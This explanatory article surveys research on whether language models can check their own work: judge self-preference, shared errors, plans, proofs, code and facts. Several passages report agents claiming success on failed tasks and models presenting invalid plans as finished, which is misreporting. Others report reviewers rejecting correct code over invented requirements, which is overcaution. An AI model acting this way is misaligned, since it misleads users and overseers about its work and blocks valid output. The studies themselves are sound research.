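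Precise criteria do not remove this leniency. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as judges using rubrics (written lists of criteria). On IFEval, the criteria were instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. On LiveCodeBench, they were unit tests for code. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for outputs from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

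The table shows the ratios for the largest judge in each family and for GPT-5. HealthBench contains medical conversations with more subjective criteria and no answer key, so its reference is the majority verdict of five judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
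| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Most of the IFEval ratios are compatible with no bias, including GPT-5's, whose interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The LiveCodeBench results are much clearer for some judges. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is partly a result of its strength, because it made so few mistakes about other models' code that even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. On HealthBench, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. On IFEval, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Direct comparisons between two outputs showed much more self-preference than rubrics did.

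Models may favour their own work because they recognise it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested this recognition on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one text alone, but much of this success came from choosing the better text. In these comparisons, their accuracy closely tracked how often they rated their own text as better (R² of 0.61–0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the other text came from a stronger model, they often did worse than chance because they claimed that text as their own.

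Learning to recognise its own text can still make a model favour that text. When the researchers trained three models to identify their own text, the models also rated it as the better of two texts more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. The questions about quality and authorship had almost the same wording, so part of the increase may have come from a trained habit of picking the same text for both. But the training could also increase self-preference on AlpacaEval, a separate test in which models rank answers to general instructions.

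### How much self-preference survives a control

A model acting as a judge can appear to prefer its own work because it is unsure which answer is right. Suppose it answers a hard question wrongly and must then choose between its answer and a right one. If it cannot tell which is right and guesses, it will pick its own answer half the time. An experiment that counts these choices as self-preference would measure a rate of 50%, even though the model has no preference for its own work.

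Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model and having the judge repeat the comparison with the better answer. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge favoured its own poor answer more than the other model's. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

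Before the correction, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time on QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions. After the correction, its self-preference was −7.6 points, meaning it favoured the other model's wrong answers slightly more than its own. On AlpacaEval, it favoured its own wrong answers 39.1% of the time before the correction, and its self-preference afterwards was 6.8 points, which was still significant.

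The self-preference that remained was larger in more capable judges. In the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, it was absent in the three models with up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The objection therefore explains most of the effect in weak judges, but does not justify ignoring the effect in strong ones. But AlpacaEval has no answer key, and three other language models decided which answers were better, so some of the remaining preference could be a reasonable difference in taste.

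The objection applies less to the LiveCodeBench results, where unit tests determine which code is wrong. Pombal and colleagues also compared how judges treated their own failures with how they treated other models' failures. They report that the bias persisted after controlling for item difficulty and judge quality.

The uncorrected figures still matter to someone deciding whether to use self-critique, because a model that approves its wrong answer out of uncertainty does as much damage as one that favours its own work. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it will not help a model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

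### Errors that the answer and the review share

A model can approve its own errors more often than other models' errors even if it doesn't recognise or favour its own text. If it misreads a scan while answering, it may misread it the same way while reviewing, but it might easily spot another model's mistake on a different scan.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six openly available models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged the answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting 70%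 to 90% of its own.

The researchers adjusted these figures for judges that accept almost everything and for models whose errors are easy to accept. This adjustment does not separate favouritism from a misreading that affects both the answer and the review, but a further experiment supports the misreading explanation. When models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A model cannot favour an answer it has not seen, so most of these errors must have come from how the model handled the question and the image.

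Shared errors limit what repeated review can achieve. Suppose that 70 of 100 wrong answers come from a misreading the model repeats in every review, and the other 30 are slips that each review has a 50% chance of catching. On average, the first review catches 15 errors and five reviews catch about 29, but more reviews can't catch more than 30. If we assumed from the first result that every review catches 15% of the remaining errors, we would expect five reviews to catch about 56.

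Errors were even more persistent when Jin and colleagues used the models' verdicts as feedback over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5–5.9% ended up right.

Repeated review works better on calculation slips than on errors of logic or understanding. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, up to three rounds of checking and solving again fixed 68% of GPT-3.5's wrong solutions but only 20% of DeepSeek's. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while most of DeepSeek's involved faulty logic or a misunderstanding of the problem. These categories are rough because the models classified their own errors. The study also did not measure how many right answers the extra rounds would have changed to wrong ones.

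Agreement among repeated answers has the same weakness. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each database question five times. When the answer the user would see was wrong, at least two of the other four gave the same result about two-thirds of the time. In their example, the question is how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identification code. A model without this information will give the same wrong answer each time and find no error in its query. Missing facts about the wider world cause the same problem on factual questions.

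A review is more likely to catch a shared error if the model has to answer a different question. Jin and colleagues had a model answer again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, the model worked out the smallest visible difference that would decide between them. A fresh session examined the image for that feature alone, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. The method cannot help when the second answer repeats the first error, because there is no disagreement to test.

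Another model may not share the original model's misreading. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a strong reviewer from another model family found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, compared with 48% and 37% for the original model in a fresh session. The two best reviewers found only 26–31% of errors that depended on the operational context.

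## Constraint problems, planning, mathematics and code

A model reviewing its own answer is less likely to repeat its original mistake if it can test the answer against fixed rules instead of going over the same reasoning again. Logic problems, plans, formal proofs and programs all have such rules. But the model still has to apply them correctly, and models have sometimes failed to, even where a few lines of code could do the check perfectly.

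### Checking a formula by hand

In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to make every clause true, and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is. Take three variables and five clauses, and suppose a model proposes x1 true, x2 true and x3 false:

| Clause | Draft: x1 true, x2 true, x3 false | Change x3 to true | Also change x2 to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | true | true | true |
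| not x1 or x3 | **false** | true | true |
| not x2 or not x3 | true | **false** | true |
| x2 or x3 | true | true | true |
| x1 or not x2 | true | true | true |

The draft fails the second clause. Changing x3 fixes that clause but breaks the third, and also changing x2 satisfies all five clauses. The model fills in each cell by looking up two values, which requires neither insight nor knowledge of how it arrived at the draft.

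Finding the answer takes more work, since only one of the eight possible settings satisfies this formula. A sample problem from Stav and colleagues has 19 variables, which gives 524,288 possible settings, but checking one setting means going through only 40 clauses.

The check is this easy only when the model proposes a setting to test. Every formula in the experiment had a solution, and the prompt included this fact. If a model instead answered that a formula had no solution, there would be no setting to test, and checking the answer could take as much work as solving the problem.

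### Repairs and harms on six benchmarks

Stav and colleagues gave 234 formulas to each of five models. Across all five, the review repaired 212 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. Mistral Large spoiled the most, 5 of its 234 answers (2.1%). The paper reports that the review removed 65.66% of errors on average across models, but this average gives Gemini 3 Pro's 7 errors the same weight as Mistral's 153. If we pool the errors, the review removed 57%.

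Each cell in the table gives the recovery rate (the percentage of wrong answers corrected), then the harm rate (the percentage of right answers made wrong). Both are calculated from the paper's counts of the four outcomes. BBEH is BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and HLE is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
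| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / <1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / <1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / <1 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

On the two reasoning benchmarks, the review changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong (Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH multiple choice). On HLE, four of the models lost more than half of their right answers and still gained accuracy, because they started with only 9.5% to 16.5% right. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a review that guessed again would lose most of the lucky ones and pick up others. A model that corrected wrong answers and lost right ones at Haiku's rates would lose accuracy if it started above about 14%, so the HLE gains are weak evidence that the models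 recognised their errors.

The satisfiability gains are much harder to explain by guessing, but the prompts may account for part of them. The first prompt asked for a setting that satisfies every clause, but only the review prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues confirmed that the review prompt added no new information about the task, but it did add a method. A single prompt that asked the model to find a setting and then test each clause might have achieved some of the same gain. And without a comparison with voting using the same amount of computation, we can't conclude that review is the best use of the extra computation.

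Within BBEH, gains correlated with rated verifiability (0.65) and reasoning (0.54). The number of errors to fix doesn't fully explain this, since the models' initial accuracy on a problem type barely predicted the gain (0.05). The two raters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also agreed closely. But the correlation with verifiability was 0.68 for Haiku and only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. Bracket matching, the problem type rated most verifiable, gained just 3.1 points. Both raters may also be wrong in the same way about what models can easily check.

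Stav and colleagues included three word games to test whether a review could serve as a second opinion when there was no clear error to find. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt attributed the proposed guess to "another player". Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and game, but only five of the rises were statistically significant. The largest rise was in Wordle, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score went from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it revised 0.0% of its guesses, so small differences in these games may be noise.

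In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Haiku's score fell from 0.990 to 0.889 after it changed almost all of its clues. Gemini 3 Pro changed 38.4% and gained the most, from 1.890 to 2.068. But Flash Lite changed 85% and also gained, so a high revision rate is a reason to check whether the review is doing harm, but doesn't prove that it is.

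The study doesn't cover long-form writing or programming.

### Planning: easy to check, but often checked badly

Checking a plan is almost as mechanical as checking a formula. Each action has preconditions. In Blocksworld, for example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The checker goes through the actions in order, tests each one's preconditions, updates the positions of the blocks, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. A program called VAL does this reliably.

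*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld planning problems, with up to 15 rounds of checking and revision. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems without review, 55% when it checked its own plans and 88% when VAL, an external plan validator, checked them. With self-critique, it ended with 45 invalid plans, 38 of which it had approved.

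That 84% exaggerates GPT-4's leniency, because the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. When it rejected an invalid plan, it wrote another, and the 84% doesn't count the rejected plan. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 approved 18.6% of the invalid plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. Even at that rate, a model that kept writing invalid plans and had an independent 18.6% chance of approving each one would approve one within 15 rounds about 95% of the time.

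On other problems that are just as easy to check, GPT-4 made the opposite error and rejected most correct answers. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and anyone can check the result by looking at each connection. GPT-4 approved only 6.5% of the wrong colourings, but it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, often citing connections that did not exist. Self-critique lowered its success rate from 16% to 2%. In a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and objects, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans.

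Stechly and colleagues also tested whether the content of a critique mattered, using perfect checks in place of GPT-4's own. For colourings, detailed feedback was no better than asking the same question again. GPT-4 solved 37% of the problems when told the first error in each attempt, and 40% when given up to 15 fresh attempts with no feedback. Detailed feedback did better in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when told which action had failed and why, compared with 68% for fresh attempts. With 100 problems per task, only the Blocksworld difference is large enough to be meaningful.

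Bohnet and colleagues' later, more favourable results depended heavily on how they told the model to check. They removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and measured Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Accuracy started at about 56% in each case.

| Critique prompt | Accuracy after up to ten reviews |
|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and a three-step procedure for each action | 79.5% |
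| The procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action, without the procedure | 64.0% |
| A general instruction to verify the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

The model could accept a plausible-looking plan without working out where the blocks were, unless it was told to test each action's preconditions and write out the resulting state. A general request to check the plan produced almost no gain. This may also explain some of the earlier failures, since Valmeekam and colleagues had not specified what form GPT-4's critique should take.

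With the full procedure, false rejections were rare and most of the remaining errors were false acceptances. A majority vote over five critiques, with worked examples in the prompt, raised accuracy to 84.6%. On a similar set of test problems, the version without voting reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% when a perfect checker gave the verdicts. On the disguised version of Blocksworld, self-critique with voting reached 37.8% and the perfect checker 37.3%, so the limit there was the model's ability to write plans.

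Newer reasoning models write much better plans on the first attempt. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave models one attempt at each of 360 new problems from eight planning domains, without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words. VAL checked every plan, because a model can present an invalid plan as finished.

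On some older tests, some models now make few mistakes for a review to fix. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of the problems in four sets from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark. The paper's multi-agent system changed that average by only 0.1 points, though it helped GPT-5.4 a great deal.

Other results are much worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions, and the models failed on most of the problems. Their most common error was ignoring an action's preconditions. They rarely recognised when a problem was impossible, even though the prompt had warned them that this could happen. More elaborate strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper concludes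 that performance depends mostly on the underlying model, and advises developers to use an external program to block impossible actions.

A model that is blocked from taking impossible actions still has to choose well among the possible ones. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models tried to solve sliding-tile puzzles with an external program checking their moves, and none of them solved any. GPT-5-mini averaged almost 47 valid moves and got about six moves closer to the goal. Most of the other models kept returning to earlier positions. A review that only checks whether each step is allowed would approve all of those valid moves.

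These newer studies measure planning, with or without outside help. They don't show whether a reasoning model would notice that its own plan was invalid if a user asked it to check.

### Final answers, written proofs and proof checkers

Some final answers in mathematics are easy to test. To check that x = 3 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model can substitute it and get 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. Substitution doesn't show whether the answer is complete, and here x = 2 is also a solution. A count, such as the number of ways to seat eight guests, can't be checked by substitution. The model has to count again, preferably by another method to avoid repeating the same mistake.

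A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. A reviewer of the written argument should reject this solution, even though its answer matches the answer key.

Reviewing a written proof means judging whether each step follows and whether the steps together prove the claim. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders marked proofs written by language models as correct or incorrect. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the graders 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when taking the majority of five verdicts. The human baseline was 90.4%, measured on a different set of proofs that two people had graded. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%.

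These figures mostly measure how well GPT-5 judges other models' proofs. Several judges were tested on both their own and other models' proofs, and all but one were less accurate on their own. A judge's overall score therefore probably overstates how well it would critique its own work. Models can be trained directly for self-critique, as DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to grade its own proofs.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports less favourable results for model judges. It compared seven of them, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with PhD-level experts at grading proofs from university courses, and it describes the usual grading methods as poorly correlated with expert judgement. Part of the disagreement may come from the marking scale. The experts gave detailed marks using a rubric, so two graders could agree that a proof fails but disagree about how much credit it deserves.

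*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap, openly available judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost. Combining verdicts by unanimous vote made accepted proofs more likely to be correct, while majority voting accepted more of the correct proofs.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, and its errors are independent from one verdict to the next. With three verdicts per proof, a unanimous vote accepts 73% of correct proofs and 0.8% of incorrect ones, while a majority vote accepts 97% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 36% of the proofs are correct, as in the Open Proof Corpus test, about 98% of the proofs accepted by a unanimous vote are correct, compared with 84% for a majority vote. In practice, one model's errors are correlated across verdicts,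 so the benefit would be smaller.

A proof checker removes the need to judge individual steps. The model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Coq accepts it only if every step follows from the language's rules. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n. This included proving by induction that m = m + 0. The inductive step assumes that the equation holds for some number m′ and shows that it also holds for the next number.

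The agent used the assumption that m′ = m′ + 0 to replace m′ with m′ + 0. This changed both sides of the equation, so the agent then had to prove that the number after m′ + 0 equals the number after m′ + 0 + 0. Coq stopped at that line and displayed the two expressions that didn't match. The agent went back to the original equation and removed "the number after" from both sides, which left exactly the assumption, and the revised proof passed.

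Coq located the fault, and the agent interpreted the error message and wrote the repair. The agent also thought the rest of its proof was probably fine, but Coq had stopped before checking that part, so only the second run could confirm this.

### Reading code and running it

A model can review a program by reading it or by running it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off for software patches. Reading takes few resources and needs no working copy of the software, but the model may judge a patch by its style instead of its behaviour. Running the code shows how it behaves, but someone has to set up the environment, and the tests may be too weak to distinguish a good patch from a bad one.

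Models that review code only by reading it can be much too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model at the upper end of that range would unnecessarily rewrite more than half of its correct programs after self-critique.

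*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gives several reasons why a model might reject correct code. It may invent a requirement, predict a crash without evidence, or object that the code doesn't follow a common practice nobody asked for.

More structured reading can help models find subtle faults. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a template for deciding whether two patches would pass the same tests. The model has to write down what each patch does, trace each relevant test through both, and then either give a test on which they differ or argue that there is none. In one example, two patches for displaying years before 1000 looked equivalent, but one failed because of name shadowing, where a familiar name refers to something else in that part of the program. A model can find this problem by tracing the name back to its definition instead of assuming its usual meaning. The procedure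 Bohnet and colleagues used for plans similarly makes the model work out what happens at each step.

Running the code doesn't make an agent's own verdict trustworthy either. In the study by Luo and colleagues, when an agent's checks found no error, its solution was correct only 51.5% of the time on average. The table compares two of the strongest agents with the weakest.

| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Correct when checks found no error | Final accuracy |
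|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors, probably because those errors were subtler, but they repaired far more of the errors they found. Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors, but so many of its first solutions were wrong that the ones passing its checks were still less likely to be correct than those passing the stronger agents' checks.

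An agent can only check what it thinks to test. If it misunderstands the task, it will probably write tests that expect the wrong behaviour. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that writing more tests helps. Of 500 real software issues, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

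Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts to encourage or discourage four models from writing tests. The number of issues each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant, though an effect of a couple of percentage points is still possible. The agents could also run existing tests or try out code without creating a test file, so the result doesn't show that running code is useless. The test files they did write contained more print statements than assertions, and a printed value helps only if the agent notices that it is wrong.

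Agents can also report success without having achieved it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. The share in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%.

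### What a passing check leaves open

A program can pass a test for the wrong reason. If an agent patches a security hole and the original attack then fails, the patch might have closed the hole, or it might have broken the program so badly that the attack never reaches it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) therefore describes a two-way test, in which the attack must fail with the patch in place and succeed again when the patch is removed. This confirms that the patch stops the attack, but a patch that disables the whole feature would also pass, so further tests have to confirm that the program still works.

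Formal proofs have a similar gap. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of this, so someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Likewise, a valid Coq proof doesn't prove the original theorem if the formal statement leaves out part of what the theorem claims.

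Some requirements don't appear in the code or the specification. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a patch for software that could lose track of payments. An early draft issued automatic refunds, until the system's owner supplied a business rule that prohibited them. The formal tools could not have found this rule. They did show that one of the patch's protections worked if and only if an assumption held. The test environment never exercised that assumption, so someone who knew the live system would still have to determine whether it holds there.

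## Factual questions

A model can check a plan or a proof against rules, but most factual questions offer no rule to apply. If a user asks for the final score of a basketball game and the model answers 98–91, nothing in the question or the answer shows whether that is right. An unaided review then depends entirely on what the model remembers. (BoolQ is different, because its passages contain the answers.)

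### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

If the model never learned the score, it cannot find it by rereading its answer, and a second guess will almost certainly be wrong too because there are so many possible scores.

A model that learned the score too weakly to recall it may still recognise it, and can then reject a wrong draft during review. Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognition is easier because the model only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas stating a fact requires choosing the right words one after another from its whole vocabulary.

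### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight openly available models on these sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

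The training text contained only statements. In the tests, the researchers asked the models for the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and proposed a wrong cure for the models to reject. For each verdict, they asked once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that always agreeing would not raise a model's score. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cured malaria, to check that the models had not just learned to approve the new word.

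In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For a while, a model could judge a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. More training usually closed this gap, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers use to track progress, could fall steadily throughout without showing when the gap opened or closed.

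The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. This plateau was higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer. A model can therefore still verify a fact that it can no longer state, and self-critique can help most in this situation.

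In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and trained the models on the changed sentences. The models switched to the new answer and almost entirely stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The changed sentences included the new answer but no denial of the old one, and real updates often lack such denials too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive seldom lists the older statements that are now false.

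A model might approve a draft that gives the former chief executive as the current one, even though it would give the new name if asked directly. In that case, an open question ("Who is the chief executive?") is a better check than a yes-or-no question. But a yes-or-no question is better for a fact that the model can recognise but not recall.

The models learned these facts from short, clear sentences after their initial training. Davidson and colleagues expect the effects to be at least as strong with ordinary text, but they did not test this during initial training.

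### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The experiments suggest that whether a model can state or verify a fact depends on how much training text covers it. With too little text, the model can neither state nor verify the fact. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not state it. With enough, it can do both.

To look for these regimes in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. They expected the index to have the most coverage, the lottery the least, and recent years more than earlier ones. For the false statements, they changed closing values by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to ten points, or two of the five lottery numbers.

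The GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models went through the regimes in the expected order. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third. The share index reached the third regime earliest, and the lottery never fully reached it. The amount of coverage is an assumption, since only the developers know what their models were trained on.

The table shows averages over the three kinds of event, with the models at low reasoning effort.

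| Model | States the fact correctly | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Smaller models lost more of their ability to state facts than of their ability to verify them. GPT-5.4 nano declined to answer most questions about the less-covered events, which was sensible given its score. But it was less cautious when asked for verdicts, which were worse than guessing.

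Raising reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed the share of facts that any of the six models stated correctly. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but also 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Reasoning for longer does not supply a missing fact, and in some models it mostly increases the tendency to accept statements as true.

A second model is only a partly independent check. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, 2.28 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Some games are probably too obscure for either model to judge correctly.

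Davidson and colleagues also tested whether models accept outdated facts, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week. Models were worse at rejecting a song that held that rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, and the difference was largest for adjacent weeks. This resembles the multi-verse state, but the models may just be confusing dates. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, and a later song can't be an outdated answer. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks, which better fits the explanation that models accept outdated facts.

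### When approving everything is more accurate

When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games and one of them is right. If the model judges each score separately and its errors are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts both or neither. Asking it to judge the two scores is therefore much more informative than asking it for the score.

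But a judge that approves everything is also accurate when few of the proposed answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of the best trivial strategy, so if 10% of the proposals are wrong, a useful verifier must exceed 90%. With α as the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

corrected score = (1 − α) × (true answers accepted) + α × (false answers rejected) − max(α, 1 − α)

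With GPT-5.4's rates on these games, the corrected score is +34 points when half the proposals are wrong, but −9.2 points when only 10% are. Approving everything is more accurate when fewer than about 18.5% of proposals are wrong.

The verdicts can still be useful for selection despite a negative score. Even if 10% of the proposals were wrong, about 98% of the scores that GPT-5.4 accepted would be right. But the verdicts would do damage if the model replaced every score it rejected, because it would reject two true scores for every false one.

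### How an earlier study found no gap

Song and colleagues measured near-zero gaps on Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, which seems to contradict these results. The gap ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points in the Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2 families, and Song and colleagues describe the task as "non-improvable".

Davidson and colleagues reply that these facts may have had enough coverage to reach the third regime, where a model can state facts as well as it can verify them. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. It is more plausible that the facts fall into different regimes. If a model knows 40 of 100 facts well, can recognise but not state another 5, and has never learned the other 55, perfect use of recognition adds at most 5 right answers, and only if those answers appear among the model's drafts.

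The studies also got their wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, while Song and colleagues used the models' own wrong answers, which makes their test closer to self-critique. A gap can therefore exist for facts with moderate coverage without much helping a model review its own answers, and the verification rates in the table are probably higher than the same models would achieve on their own errors.

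### Checking one claim at a time

A model may also do better if it checks the claims in an answer separately. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) describes an early version of this method, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft.

In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and removes her from the list. This question is easier than the user's because it names the person, while the user's requires the model to retrieve people who fit a description.

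The model should not see the draft while it answers the checking questions, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared versions that hid the draft with a joint version, which wrote the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in view. On 56 questions like the one about politicians, 17% of the names that Llama 65B first listed were right. This rose to 29% with the joint version and 36% when the model answered all the checking questions together in a separate prompt without the draft.

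Most of that improvement came from shorter lists. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the model found more of the correct answers when it answered each checking question in a separate prompt. The share it found rose from 38% to 46%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%. The comparison was with a single unreviewed answer, so extra computation may account for some of the gain.

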